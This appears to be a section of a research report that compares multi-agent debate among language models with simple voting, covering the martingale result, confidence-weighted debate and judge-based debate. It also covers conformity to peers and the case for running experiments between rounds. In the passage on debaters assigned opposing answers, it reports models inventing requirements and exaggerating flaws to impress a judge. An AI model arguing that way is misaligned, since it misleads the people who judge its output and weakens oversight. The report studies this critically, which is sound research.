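The martingale result depends on agents treating every answer alike. To test what happens when they favor correct answers, Choi and colleagues let any agent that reached the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate, and Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%. This method requires knowing the right answers in advance. Their practical substitutes, such as letting agents keep an answer that matches the majority, improved on ordinary debate but still averaged less than the plain vote.

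Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried two other changes. The first was to draw ten answers and start the debate from five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen, and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

The martingale still holds when the first answers are diverse, because agents update in the same way. Zhu and colleagues prove that diversity helps if a debate with more distinct first answers is at least as likely to succeed as one with fewer. That assumption can fail. For example, if seven of ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the five chosen for diversity must include all three wrong answers, so the right answer's share of the votes drops from 70% to 40% at most. In their data on ordinary debates,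 the number of distinct first answers was barely correlated with how much the debate helped (0.07 and 0.02).

Their other change does break the martingale. Each agent gives its answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10, and agents give more weight to confident answers. Suppose three of five answers are right, and the right ones, given with more confidence, count for 1.2 each while the wrong ones count for 0.7. An agent that began with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for wrong answers would now have 6.6 out of 10 for the right answer, so its belief in that answer would rise from 60% to 66%. If agents were equally confident in right and wrong answers, its belief would stay at 60%. Language models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report accurate confidence and to use it when reading other agents' answers.

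Across six benchmarks, ordinary debate again did worse than voting, by 4.0 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. Debate that used confidence did better than voting, by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The votes seem to come from the untrained model, so part of this gain could come from training that improved the first answers. However, a version trained to combine answers without confidence did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that confidence also contributes.

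The counting model leaves out that an agent reading five answers can also check the reasoning in them. Liu and colleagues call this private critique and represent it as extra counts that the agent adds on its own judgment. If those counts favour the right answer more strongly than the agent's present belief does, its belief in that answer rises. In the running example, adding two counts would leave the agent's belief at 60% if it split them 60 to 40, and would raise it to 63% if it put 1.6 of them on the right answer.

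Researchers trained models to debate by showing them two conflicting solutions to a mathematics problem and rewarding a correct final answer. After this training, one round of debate among five Qwen3-8B agents scored 61.6% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.7% for a vote among the same agents. With ordinary training, debate scored slightly lower than the vote. For two smaller models trained to debate, debate beat voting by 3.5 and 1.7 points.

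But a larger vote did better still, reaching 65.0% when the trained Qwen3-8B model gave 32 answers to each question (four on one benchmark). On the same assumptions as before, one round of debate among five agents takes about as much computation as 20 answers. There is no 20-answer vote to compare it with, but the result gives little reason to think that the debate would beat a vote that used the same amount of computation.

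### Two debaters before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two models argue before a judge. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues compared more cooperative versions of debate with one in which each debater defends an assigned answer. The models debated whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake, which is close to a critic's job.

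Each method's F2 score combines the share of mistakes found with the share of flagged responses that were faulty, giving more weight to the first. For all six pairs, assigned opposition scored lower than the better of the two models working alone. In the worst case, it scored 24.9, while one of the models alone scored 82.2. The debaters invented requirements and called responses "fundamentally flawed" to impress the judge.

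Chen and colleagues explain this with game theory. A debater whose only goal is to win gains nothing by being informative, so the debate can settle into messages that give the judge no information. They prove only that this can happen, and they cite earlier experiments in which opposing debaters did help a judge. Debaters that aim to agree, on the other hand, drop useful disagreements.

In the cooperative design, the debaters still start from different answers, but they must quote the text they rely on, admit each other's good points and name possible flaws in their own case. Software checks that the quotations are exact. This design did better than a vote between the two models for all six pairs, by 3 to 13 points.

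F2 penalizes false alarms only lightly, so a system that raises many of them can still score well. On one task, the cooperative pair's scores imply that it found nearly every faulty response, but that more than a third of the responses it flagged were fine. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, its lead over voting falls to between 1 and 7 points. Voting between two models is also a weak baseline, because there is no majority when they disagree. Over ten repetitions, the cooperative design scored 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than the better model alone when the partners were about equally able, and gained less when one was much weaker.

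| Change to the debate | Source | Gain over voting, in points | Advantage over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse first answers | Zhu and colleagues | 0.7 and 1.1 | Ten first answers instead of five, and rounds of revision |
| Trained confidence | Zhu and colleagues | 1.3 and 2.5 | Training and rounds of revision |
| Both together | Zhu and colleagues | 1.7 and 2.4 | All of the above |
| Training for debate | Liu and colleagues | 1.7 to 4.9 | A round of revision |
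| Assigned opposing answers | Chen and colleagues | −54 to −1 (F2) | A longer exchange and a judge |
| Cooperative debate | Chen and colleagues | 3 to 13 (F2) | A longer exchange and a judge |

None of these results refutes the martingale theorem. Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues build on its model but change how agents update, and a debate before a judge is a different procedure from the one the theorem models. Only Chen and colleagues report a comparison at matched cost. Their cooperative debate beat both repeated sampling from either model alone and a two-model vote that used up to 28 calls.

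### When discussion does harm

The theorem describes a discussion that does no harm on average, but real discussions can lower accuracy. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B into ten groups of three and compared each group's vote before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on general knowledge in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. Many of the smaller differences could be noise, but a fall in all ten groups on common-sense questions is hard to dismiss.

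More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Agents with a right answer switched to a wrong one most often when no other agent in the group agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong.

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses may not have changed it because of them, since models also change answers when simply asked again. Hao and colleagues measured this on the 1,040 questions where their five agents disagreed and complete data were available. Each agent answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with the peers' answers, and with both their answers and their reasoning. With no information about peers, 37% of answers changed.

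Agents changed 29% of the answers that passed this check to a peer's answer after seeing the others' choices. This is a stricter measure of conformity than counting every switch. Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Discussion improved the group's vote no more than having each agent reconsider alone. Over all 4,900 questions, reconsidering alone raised the vote's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.4%. Showing the agents their peers' full reasoning also gave 77.4%, but used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected 107 group answers and made 107 correct ones wrong. On the questions they had disagreed about, individual agents were right 46% of the time after a full exchange, compared with 42% after reconsidering alone, but this did not produce a net gain in correct majorities.

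A lone agent with the right answer rarely prevailed. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right:

| Peers with the right answer | Agent's final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14% |
| 2 of 4 | 61% |
| 3 of 4 | 89% |

A single critic with a correct objection would fall in the second row. These agents were swayed more by how many others held a view than by the arguments for it, so they would make poor use of a critic.

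Researchers disagree about whether peers mislead language models more than they correct them. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small models the answers of six invented peers, without reasons. The models changed 15.6% of their initially right answers to wrong ones when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six agreed on one wrong answer. The correction rate rose much less, from 32.7% with split peers to 51.5% when all six were right.

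Their comparison makes the imbalance look larger than it is. In the split condition, three peers already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer led from the start and corrections had less room to increase. Among the unanimous groups alone, the rates are 63% and 52%. Qu and colleagues also caution that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. Hao and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. When at least one peer was right and agents had equal support for their first answers, wrong agents accepted corrections about nine percentage points more often than right agents accepted errors.

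Both studies found that models don't reliably tell good advice from bad. In the study by Qu and colleagues, asking the models to reflect before giving a final answer cut harmful changes from 64% to 41% when all the peers were wrong, but it also cut corrections from 53% to 33% when all the peers were right. Labelling some peers "team leader" or "research director" made models follow them whether they were right or wrong. A sub-agent titled "chief critic" might have the same unearned influence.

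*Silent Dissent* reports that models that yielded to their peers still represented their first premise internally. If so, the agreement at the end of a debate hides information that the models had at the start. Recording every agent's answer before the debate preserves at least some of that information.

### When agents can run experiments

The counting model leaves out two things that matter for an agent studying a neural network, the first being how much information the answers contain. An agent that reads five independent answers, each right 60% of the time, could adopt the majority's answer and be right 68% of the time. Agents in the model instead add the answers to their counts and draw a new answer from the mixture, which wastes some of the information. The theorem therefore applies to one way of updating and doesn't show that other agents' answers are worthless.

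More importantly, the model omits new evidence, such as the result of a patching experiment or of a test on a new sentence. The agents' own messages are the only information added between rounds.

Return to the feature that might respond to plural nouns in general or only in algebra, and suppose that algebra is correct. An agent gives the algebra explanation a probability of 60%. It tests "The farmers sold their horses", which has plurals but no algebra. Let the chance that the feature stays silent be 80% if the algebra explanation is right and 20% if the general one is. By Bayes' theorem, silence raises the agent's belief in algebra to 86%, and activation lowers it to 27%. Since algebra is correct, silence is four times as likely as activation, and the expected belief is

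$$0.8\times 0.857+0.2\times 0.273=0.74$$

One experiment raises the expected belief from 60% to 74%, while a round of counting other agents' answers would leave it at 60%. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the experiment's result supplies extra counts that favour the truth.

The agents should test sentences on which their explanations predict different results. If both explanations predict the same result, the agents' beliefs again form a martingale, meaning that debate is not expected to bring them closer to the correct answer. Agents can also vote directly on predictions such as "activates" or "stays silent". For free text, Choi and colleagues suggest grouping answers with similar meanings, but their test of debate on news summaries did not include a vote for comparison.

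Choi and colleagues and the groups that replied to them all used fixed questions and gave the models nothing to measure between rounds. The advantage of experiments over discussion in this report is therefore calculated rather than observed. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the falsification procedure in *ULTRADISCOVERY* added hardly any findings.

A trial on circuits with known functions could measure how much of any gain comes from discussion. Agents in the first group would work alone to explain each component, then vote on a common list of explanations. Agents in the second would exchange answers before voting. Agents in the third would use their disagreements to choose the next experiment and vote after seeing the result. All three groups would run the same number of experiments, but the first two would choose theirs without discussion.
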